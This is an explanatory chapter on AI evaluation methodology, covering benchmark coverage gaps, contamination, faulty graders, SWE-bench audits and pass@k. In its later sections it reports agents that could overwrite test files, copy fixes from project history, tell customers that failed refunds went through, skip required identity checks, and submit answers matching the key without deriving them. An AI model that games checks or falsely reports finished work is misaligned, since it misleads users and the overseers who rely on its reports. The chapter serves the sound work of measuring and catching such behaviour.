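A set of items can leave out part of the ability, or it can require something besides the ability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which concerns psychological research on language models, gives an extreme example of the first error, in which a single moral dilemma is used to represent all ethical reasoning. An evaluator can test whether an omission matters by adding items of the missing kind. If M scores 90% on the old items and 40% on the new ones, the old score was misleading. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that helps find omissions. The user describes an intended use, and the tool retrieves related items from many benchmarks so the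 user can see which aspects of that use have few or no items.

The second error usually makes a model look worse than it is. Suppose the bookkeeping test requires answers in a file format with twenty fields, uses terms from German tax law, and comes with 3,000 words of instructions. A separate control can reveal the effect of each demand:

- For the format, the evaluator supplies the correct entries in plain words and asks M only to convert them. Any errors are then errors of format.
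- For background knowledge, the evaluator adds a glossary of the tax terms. If the score rises from 60% to 85%, unfamiliar terms caused much of the shortfall.
- For the instructions, the evaluator cuts every rule that the item does not need and runs the item again.

Whether a demand is unrelated depends on the claim. A firm in Berlin would count German tax law as part of the job.

An item can also require too little. If M can answer a question about a ledger without seeing the ledger, the question's wording reveals the answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a related trade-off in writing instructions. In a study of attitudes to risk, a vague prompt may lead a model to just calculate the average payoff, while a very explicit one may measure only how well the model follows instructions. Similarly, if the prompt tells M to look for duplicate invoices, the item no longer tests whether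 M would notice them unprompted.

### What existing benchmarks leave untested

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the job families and skills in O*NET. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, of which GPT-5 classified a sample of about 10,000. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the job families and 85.4% of the skills. The number of tasks in a benchmark was a poor guide to its coverage. WebShop, with 12,251 online shopping tasks, covered 8.7% of the job families, while GDPval, with 220 professional tasks, covered 47.8%.

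The tasks were mostly in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management. For legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check. The imbalance undermines claims about work in general, but a test of bug fixing doesn't need to cover law. The coverage figures also overstate how much work is tested, because one matching task is enough to count a job family as covered.

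Gaps in benchmark coverage also matter to regulators. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. The tendency to state falsehoods as fact accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage. No question concerned self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for much finer gaps, using a model's internal activity in place of a list of jobs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of components, few of them active at once. Software labels each component with the concept that seems to activate it, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". The researchers ran each benchmark's items through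 a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and calculated

coverage of a concept = its activity on the benchmark ÷ the average activity of all concepts on that benchmark

Bohacek and colleagues called a concept missing if its mean coverage over ten benchmarks was almost zero, where a coverage of 1 means the concept gets the average amount of attention. The ten benchmarks included GSM8K and tests of logic, factual accuracy and social bias. About 1% of the concepts (314) were missing, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information".

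Individual benchmarks also lacked concepts that seem central to their purpose. AGI Eval, which tests reasoning, had nothing on "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". In a further analysis with another small model, SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, had little on compilers or computer security, and MMLU had nothing on the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The SWE-bench result is convincing because anyone can confirm that none of the benchmark's twelve source projects is a compiler or a security tool. The list of 314 is weaker evidence because the method measures activity on the text of the items, and concepts that describe an assistant's replies may be rare in any set of questions. The method also cannot detect a concept that the model does not represent, and a second autoencoder gave similar themes but not the same concepts. The results are most useful as suggestions for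 a person to check.

### Real, partly real and constructed tasks

Real tasks come from work that someone did. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 bug fixes from popular Python projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, it includes only fixes that came with changes to the project's tests. Real tasks include problems that no evaluator would think to invent, but any gaps in the records carry over to the tasks. SWE-bench Verified leaves out bugs that programmers fixed without changing a test.

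Partly real tasks simulate some of the situation. In τ-bench, for example, an agent serves airline or shop customers played by a language model. *Measurement Without Validity* describes an experiment that compared such simulated customers with real people. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

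Constructed tasks let the evaluator fill gaps, control the difficulty and know the right answer in advance, but they are often too simple. Wang and colleagues found that many machine-generated tasks capture only fragments of real work, while tasks written by people tend to combine more fields and skills. For the shop, a sensible mixture would use real ledgers for the routine entries and to set the proportions of different kinds of entry, and constructed entries for rare events like the coffee bill.

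Tasks that depend on the outside world also stop working. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven of its recorded failures (4.7%) to broken tasks, including some that relied on defunct search engines. It recommends replaying a sample of tasks before release to check that they are solvable.

### Items whose answers the model may have seen

Reusing old test items saves work and allows comparison with earlier models, but the answers may have reached the new model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways this can happen, based on the remedy each requires.

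| Route | What reaches the model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the item itself, perhaps reworded or translated | keep the items out of training data |
| Derivative | the document behind the item, such as a published medical case | track sources, and write items that combine several |
| Temporal | the outcome that the item asks the model to predict | use events still undecided when training ended |
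| Distributional | many other items with the same pattern | vary names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| Acquired | the answer, which the model finds during the test | isolate the test and read the record of the run |

Keeping the test set private closes only the direct route. A private medical test can still fail if its questions come from published cases.

Direct exposure remains a serious problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, keep writing after they had answered a test item, then compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, and 80.1% of GSM8K with its answers. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9.1% and 0.8%. None of this text was in the prompts, so reproducing it is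 strong evidence that ERNIE's training data included the tests.

It is less clear how much this raised ERNIE's scores. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. But a model may also be able to solve a problem it has memorised. On GSM8K, the adjustment lowered ERNIE's score from 91.21 to 17.21. The items without a detected leak could contribute at most 19.9 points, so ERNIE solved about 86% of them, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. Some of the items without a detected leak may still have leaked, so the 86% could be inflated too. The adjusted ranking is therefore a worst case for ERNIE and does not show that it is the weakest model.

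Exposure is hard to avoid when items come from public sources. OpenAI gave contamination as one reason for no longer reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). An alternative is to write new items. According to Epoch AI, the makers of DeepSWE wrote 113 programming tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned. But new items become less reliable once they are public. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared models' scores on 89 DeepSWE tasks with their scores on versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. As with the rewritten GSM8K problems, part of each drop may be because the changed versions were harder.

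A rewritten test therefore needs its own control. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, paraphrasing alone produced a gap of about 0.21 in uncontaminated models. The evaluator should give both versions to a model that has not seen the originals, and suspect contamination only if another model's drop is clearly larger.

An agent with web access can find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between search results that reveal the benchmark's name, pages that give context for the question, and pages that contain the question and its answer. Cutting off the internet would prevent this, but make it impossible to test web research. Angulo and colleagues point out that this contamination happens in a particular run, so a benchmark's makers cannot rule it out in advance. Whoever reports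 the score therefore has to check the run for contamination.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

A task for an agent includes files, tools and a program that inspects the result, and a fault in any of them can distort the score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, published a checklist based on two conditions:

- *Task validity*: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question.
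- *Outcome validity*: the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The table lists some of the faults in the versions they examined.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | 38% of the requests are impossible by design, and leaving the database unchanged counts as success | an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
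| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | the agent can overwrite the test files | an agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | the tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | the grader ignores irrelevant additions to an answer and accepts some empty replies | scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
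| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | websites changed after release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | score 28 points too low for one leading agent |

On the airline tasks, the agent that did nothing scored higher than one based on GPT-4o, which solved 35%. Some tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent can pass them without responding. These requests belong in the test because a booking agent should refuse them, but a better task would require the agent to look up the ticket and explain the refusal.

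Zhu and colleagues use this case to illustrate poor task validity, yet in their detailed assessment τ-bench passes every task check and loses the marks under outcome validity. The two conditions are hard to separate when the definition of success is itself at fault. Fortunately, an evaluator can find the problem without classifying it, by running a few checks before release:

- Run an agent that does nothing. If it passes a task, that task or its grader is faulty.
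- Run a reference solution, often called an oracle. If it fails, the task may be impossible or the grader may be wrong.
- Keep the answers and test files out of the agent's reach, and clear leftover data between runs. KernelBench once left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them.
- Fix the versions of all software, and avoid live websites that may change.
- Investigate odd results in a trial run, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones.

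CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. One task was to make a website contact a forbidden server, but a suspicious run of successes revealed that agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%. The grader for another attack searched a database log for the command SLEEP without checking that the command had run, which inflated results by 32.5%.

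A shortcut makes a task invalid even if no current agent takes it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identified 24 tasks with shortcuts in the AutoLab benchmark, although several agents had solved such tasks properly. Their successes are still evidence about those runs, but the next agent may take the shortcut, so the evaluator has to remove it.

### Tasks that no agent solves

Unsolved tasks need the same checks, because people cite them as evidence of what AI cannot do. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 639 tasks from the production of Terminal-Bench 3, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. No agent had honestly passed 125 of them. The reference solution failed on 14 of these, technical breakdowns caused at least half the failures on eight, and four could be passed only by tricking the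 grader. For another 21, there was too little evidence that anyone could solve them.

That leaves 78 tasks as candidates for real difficulty, and for 53 of these the reference solution had run only once. Failing even a sound task may not show that an agent lacks the intended ability, because the agent can use up its effort installing software before it reaches the hard part. Difficulty is also hard to judge from pass rates, because a flawed task and a sound but difficult one could have similar rates. Among the tasks that reviewers rejected, agents passed an average of 17% of attempts when the instructions were ambiguous and 18% when the set-up was broken or unpredictable.

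## Writing and checking the rule for success

Suppose a model records a £40,000 coffee bill in a shop's ledger and later notes in its monthly summary that coffee costs seem high. The model has succeeded if the ledger only has to match the invoices, but failed if it should have questioned the bill before recording it. The evaluator settles this by writing a success criterion, the rule for when an attempt counts as successful. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, then applies the rule to every attempt. A sensible rule can still produce misleading scores if the grader applies it badly.

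### Types of grader

| Grader | Suitable work | Good work it may reject | Bad work it may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | a number, date or name | the right answer in another format | a lucky guess, or a right answer from wrong working |
| Software test | code, or changes to a database | a sound solution that differs from the one the tests assume | faults that no test covers |
| Rubric (a list of points to check) | reports and advice | a good approach that the rubric's writer did not foresee | work that covers every point but is poor as a whole |
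| Model judge | long or varied answers in large numbers | work that differs from a reference answer | confident claims about unfinished work |
| Expert comparison | professional work with no single right answer | sound work in a style the expert dislikes | polished work with well-hidden errors |
| Acceptance by users | work that someone will rely on | work that breaks a local custom nobody mentioned | faults that appear only later |

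Grading with exact answers or software tests costs little, and anyone can repeat it and get the same verdict. But it limits the evaluator to tasks whose results a program can check.

A rubric handles more kinds of work and shows where an answer lost marks, but a person or model still has to apply it. The evaluator must also decide whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. For example, a set of accounts that gets nine points out of ten may be useless if it lost the tenth for getting the total wrong.

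In an expert comparison, a specialist picks the better of two pieces of work, often one by a model and one by a person. This avoids having to define "good enough", but the result depends on how good the other piece was. Reviewers can also judge one piece of work as a whole. OpenAI uses trained reviewers this way for GDPval, its test of professional tasks, and describes the approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

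User acceptance comes closest to measuring what a buyer wants to know, but it is slow to collect and depends on which users the evaluator asks. Evaluators can combine graders, for example by running software tests first and having a person review only the work that passes.

### How grader errors distort a score

Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of good work that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of bad work that it accepts. Then

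observed rate = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*

A perfect grader has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, as Zhu and colleagues' checklist requires under outcome validity. If instead *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, a model with a true rate of 60% scores 62% (0.54 + 0.08), and one with a true rate of 80% scores 76% (0.72 + 0.04). The grader raises the weaker model's score, lowers the stronger model's and shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 14. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *a* − *b*, which is 0.7 here.

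At a true rate of two-thirds, the two errors cancel and the score is exactly right, even though the grader misjudges many individual attempts. An accurate score is therefore weak evidence that the grader is reliable.

If the evaluator knows *a* and *b*, the formula can be turned round to give the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

This works for comparing models only if the grader has the same error rates for each model. Suppose M truly succeeds 60% of the time and N 70%, and the grader accepts 90% of the good work from both. M writes persuasive summaries, so the grader also accepts 50% of M's bad work but only 10% of N's. M then scores 74% and N scores 66%, which reverses their true order.

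Audits often report the share of accepted work that is bad. This share differs from *b* because it depends on how good the models were as well as on the grader. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, it is about 13% when the true rate is 60% and about 47% when the true rate is 20%.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Software repair is the best-studied case because several groups have checked the same grader in different ways. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 12 open-source Python projects. It kept 2,294 that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it.

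The model receives the description of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It does not see the tests. The grader applies the model's patch (its edits to the code) and runs two groups of tests:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests check whether the patch fixes the problem.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests check whether everything else still works. The median task has 51 of these.

The attempt succeeds only if every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix therefore counts as a failure, the same as a fix that breaks something else or no valid patch at all.

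The projects' developers wrote the tests to check one change. For that purpose, a test can safely depend on a function name the developer chose, or skip a mistake the developer did not make. But a model may choose another name or make that mistake, so the same tests can reject good patches and accept bad ones.

OpenAI tried to remove the worst cases in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

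Mistakes can also occur after the tests have run. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an audit that fixed the software that reads the test results. This fix alone changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws that would make success extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

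In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A model could solve the problem and still fail the tests because it had given the function a different name.

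In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three problems in a mathematics function. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

Flaws like these also give an advantage to models that have seen the original fix. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. The grader therefore accepts a larger share of good work from a model that remembers the project's history, so *a* differs between models.

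The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the other 362 tasks may contain more. If OpenAI's reviewers were right about most of the 82, Epoch AI's earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were flawed is too low. Epoch AI based that estimate partly on the fact that the projects' maintainers had merged every reference fix, but a merged fix shows only that one solution was acceptable, and the tests may still reject other acceptable solutions.

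### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had added a list of requirements and the expected function names to each task description to try to prevent unfair rejections. It reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored much lower without them, because the tests accept only a narrow set of solutions.

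Later in 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

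The flaws affected scores in both directions. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions misled models or omitted requirements that the tests enforced. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model fails only about 144 tasks, so even if all of those were among the 200 broken ones, it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the agents' count, only about 30 tasks had tests that checked too little, so the model must also have passed some tasks with other flaws. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered the original change, or copied the solution from the project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports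 that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions this way.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, also found many lenient tests. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an address. In another, the tests required a wrong answer. The original developers had made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark uses their tests from before they corrected the mistake. The audit relied on Claude's analysis, so its overall rates need checking, but readers can verify these two examples in the code.

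### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. The model then wrote deliberately faulty fixes that passed the original tests, and wrote more tests to catch those faults.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the old tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. If the new tests were right and every patch that failed the old tests was bad, then 37.8% of this agent's patches were bad. The old tests accepted 16.6 of those 37.8 percentage points, so *b* is 0.44.

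In one task, the code had to give a database password to another program as text. The developers' fix converted the password to text. 25 patches did not, but they passed the original tests, which used only text passwords. They failed when a new test supplied a number. Whether this is a serious fault depends on whether anyone would set the password as a number, which the tests don't show.

Adding tests can also cause good patches to fail. Wu and colleagues report that the makers of SWE-ABS found new tests that depended on details of the developers' own fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but any they missed would make the 19.8% too high.

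*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared passing patches with the developers' fixes and found that 29.6% behaved differently on at least one generated test. These differences are not necessarily mistakes. Wu and colleagues report that people who examined 77 of these patches judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. The issue description often does not specify what the program should do in an unusual case.

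### What maintainers would accept

Even a patch that works may be too badly written for a project to use. In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 model-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

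Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

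The adjustment is a special case of the formula for grader errors, with *a* = 0.68 and *b* = 0. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would imply a true rate of (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, rather than 50%. The real gap could therefore be larger than METR's estimate.

Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable changes. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might fix many of the stylistic problems.

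The study was also limited to one harness and 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The reviewers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human-written changes, which would raise the baseline. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but it considers that evidence weak.

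### Why the audits point in different directions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that scores are too low, and METR's study suggests that they are too high. Both can be right about the same grader. Suppose a model attempts 100 bugs and truly fixes 80. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, the grader produces these verdicts:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good fixes | 72 | 8 |
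| Bad fixes | 4 | 16 |

Estimating the true success rate requires checking both the fixes the grader accepted and the ones it rejected. Of the 76 accepted fixes, 72 are good, and of the 24 rejected fixes, 8 are good, so the true rate is 80 out of 100. Someone who checked only the rejected fixes would conclude that the grader is too strict, while someone who checked only the accepted ones would find four bad fixes and conclude that it is too lenient.

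OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, where unfair rejections are easiest to find. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed, so they could find only wrongful acceptances among them. They also reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found an unfair rejection for only one issue, or 3.7%. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

The two groups also applied different standards. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject a working fix, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge the patch. A fix that works but is hard to read is therefore acceptable by OpenAI's standard but not by METR's. OpenAI also counted flawed tasks, whereas METR counted unacceptable patches, and one flawed task can affect many patches or none.

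The right standard depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model can make a program behave correctly needs good tests and can ignore style. If the claim is that the model can contribute to a project without supervision, the project's maintainers need to judge its work.

### False claims of completion

An agent's own report is a poor basis for grading. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs of customer-service agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark compares the system's final state with the state the task required, and the two differed in 1,730 runs.

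Advani then checked whether the agent had claimed success in its last message, such as by telling a customer that a refund had gone through. It had done so in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which may have made false claims less likely. But telecom was the only setting where the customer could do this, so something else about those tasks might explain the difference.

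Language models were bad at detecting these false claims. Advani tried five judges with several prompts, including one that supplied the full specification of the task. The best AUROC was 0.65. AUROC here is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had done the work. A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled runs reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old, and newer ones may do better.

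The problem continued in newer agents. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five models on tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. They re-ran the benchmark's grader on the saved files before calling a claim false, which separates dishonest reports from grading errors. On 97 tasks, they confirmed false claims in 17 runs by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's were milder overstatements not tied to a specific defect, such as a report that every check had passed when the model's own figures fell short.

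False claims lower a score only if the success criterion covers them. If the criterion checks only whether a refund was issued, an agent that fails and admits it gets the same zero as one that fails and tells the customer the money is coming. The second agent does more harm, so an evaluator who cares about that harm should report false claims separately.

### When the steps should count

Sometimes an agent reaches the right result by breaking a rule. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They had GPT-5 judge runs on τ-bench against six conditions. An agent had to follow the company's policy, describe the policy correctly, report data accurately, do what it said it had done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. The table gives success rates on the retail tasks, in percent.

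| Agent | Correct result | Correct result and all six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 |

Mistral beats Kimi when only results count but falls behind when the conditions count too. Across the retail and airline tasks, between 27% and 78% of each model's successes broke at least one condition, according to the judge. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 of these flagged successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. They checked only runs the judge had flagged, so their check does not measure how many violations the judge missed.

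The six conditions cover very different kinds of failure. If an agent invents a refund amount, the customer gets a bad result even if the database is correct. If it skips a required identity check and the customer turns out to be genuine, the result is fine, but skipping the check was dangerous. The rule treats both failures the same as a minor misstatement of policy, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

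Severity matters even more in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs (83%) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One common violation was messaging the customer and using a tool in the same turn, which happened in 128 of the model's 140 runs. The system's instructions prohibited this, but few customers would mind, so the 83% figure is weak evidence that the successes were unsafe.

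The steps an agent takes should count toward success when they are part of the job. For example, an airline agent is supposed to check who is asking before cancelling a ticket, so an agent that skips the check has not done the job properly. Steps should also count when they cause harm that does not show in the final result, such as when an agent reads private records it did not need.

A third reason applies to claims about ability. A patch copied from the project's history may be perfect, but it does not show that the model can fix bugs. Sediqin and colleagues checked for this problem by tracing where each correct value in an agent's answer came from. Among runs the benchmark had recorded as passes, they found unearned answers in 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were mostly values that matched the answer key but did not appear in any program's output or in anything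 the agent had read. This does not show that the agent meant to cheat. The method misses invented values that the agent passes through a program, so some of the remaining passes may also be unearned.

Sediqin and colleagues accepted a pass only if the grader gave the same verdict when re-run, the agent reached the answer legitimately and made no seriously false claim, and the result was stable over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all the conditions, as did 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench. These figures are low partly because the rule is strict, rejecting even passes whose grader nobody can re-run. Unstable results were the main cause of rejection on Terminal-Bench.

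If none of these reasons applies, the evaluator should not require a particular method. Marking down a correct and reliable solution because a person would have solved the problem differently is the mistake that Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

### How far verdicts depend on the grader

People disagree about software even when they have time to study it. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers for each patch. All five agreed on only 118, or 62%. The developers did not maintain the projects, and maintainers might agree more often.

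Model judges have similar problems. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) built tests of coding agents from software changes at Meta and used GPT-5.5 to compare each agent's patch with the one Meta had adopted. In two related benchmarks, up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-5.5 but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. An evaluator could use either judge to choose the best agent, but a statement such as "the agent passes 60% of tasks" would depend heavily on the judge.

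Engineers at Meta also reviewed 58 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, GPT-5.5 had failed the agent on a task whose description left out details of the adopted patch. Like the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified, it penalised the agent for not doing something the task hadn't asked for. A different grader would not fix that, because the fault is in the task description.

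To report how well two graders agree, evaluators should correct for chance. If two graders each accept 90% of the work at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these graders agree on 90% of cases, κ is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Kappa works when the same two graders sort every item into categories. *Measurement Without Validity* recommends Fleiss' kappa when several graders take turns but every item gets the same number of verdicts, and Krippendorff's alpha when some verdicts are missing or the scores form a scale. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that it surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure. The papers were chosen to illustrate particular problems, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field.

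High agreement between judges does not make their verdicts correct. Two judges that both trust a confident closing message will agree, and both will be wrong when the message is false.

### Checking a grader before using it

An evaluator can estimate *a* and *b* by giving the grader work of known quality. Shahidi and colleagues did this on 142 tasks. Their judge accepted the company's own patch every time, and never accepted a patch that only added a comment or one that belonged to another task. When they submitted half of the correct patch, the judge accepted it 8% to 28% of the time. A grader's *b* therefore depends on the kind of bad work it receives, and a test with obviously bad examples will make the grader look better than it is. The test should also include correct solutions that take a different approach from the company's own patch, which is the easiest good work to recognise.

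After the models have run, the evaluator should draw random samples of both accepted and rejected attempts and have people judge them without seeing the grader's verdict. The reviewers need an "undecided" option. Without one, 51 of the verdicts on the 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fixes would have been little better than guesses. If reviewers are undecided about many attempts, the success criterion is usually incomplete, and the evaluator should clarify it and grade every model again.

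Shahidi and colleagues had an AI agent build each benchmark and revise it until stronger models outscored weaker ones. Their rules allowed changes to the grader only on evidence from outside the benchmark, because otherwise the agent could have adjusted the grader until the models ranked in the expected order. If an evaluator has to replace the grader, the old pass mark no longer represents the same standard. A model that scored 60% with GPT-5.5 as the judge might score about 71% with Claude Opus 4.8 and clear a 70% pass mark without having improved.

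## Setting the level of success required, and revising it

A pass mark of 70% doesn't specify what is being counted. A language model's output is partly random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose one model fixes 70 of 100 bugs every time and never fixes the other 30, while another fixes each of the 100 bugs on seven attempts out of ten. Both average 70%. A programmer who knew which 70 bugs the first model fixes could let it handle those without checking its work, but would have to check all of the second model's fixes.

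### One success, an average or an unbroken run

If a model attempts a task *k* times, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, an evaluator can report any of these figures:

- the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k
- the average success rate, *p*
- the chance that every attempt succeeds, *p*ᵏ, which they call pass^k

At 50% per attempt, four attempts give 94%, 50% and 6%.

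A mathematician whose software checks every proof can let a model try a hundred times and keep the one proof that works, so pass@k is the right measure. An airline using a model to handle refunds gets one attempt per customer, and wrong refunds go out along with the right ones, so it should care more about pass^k.

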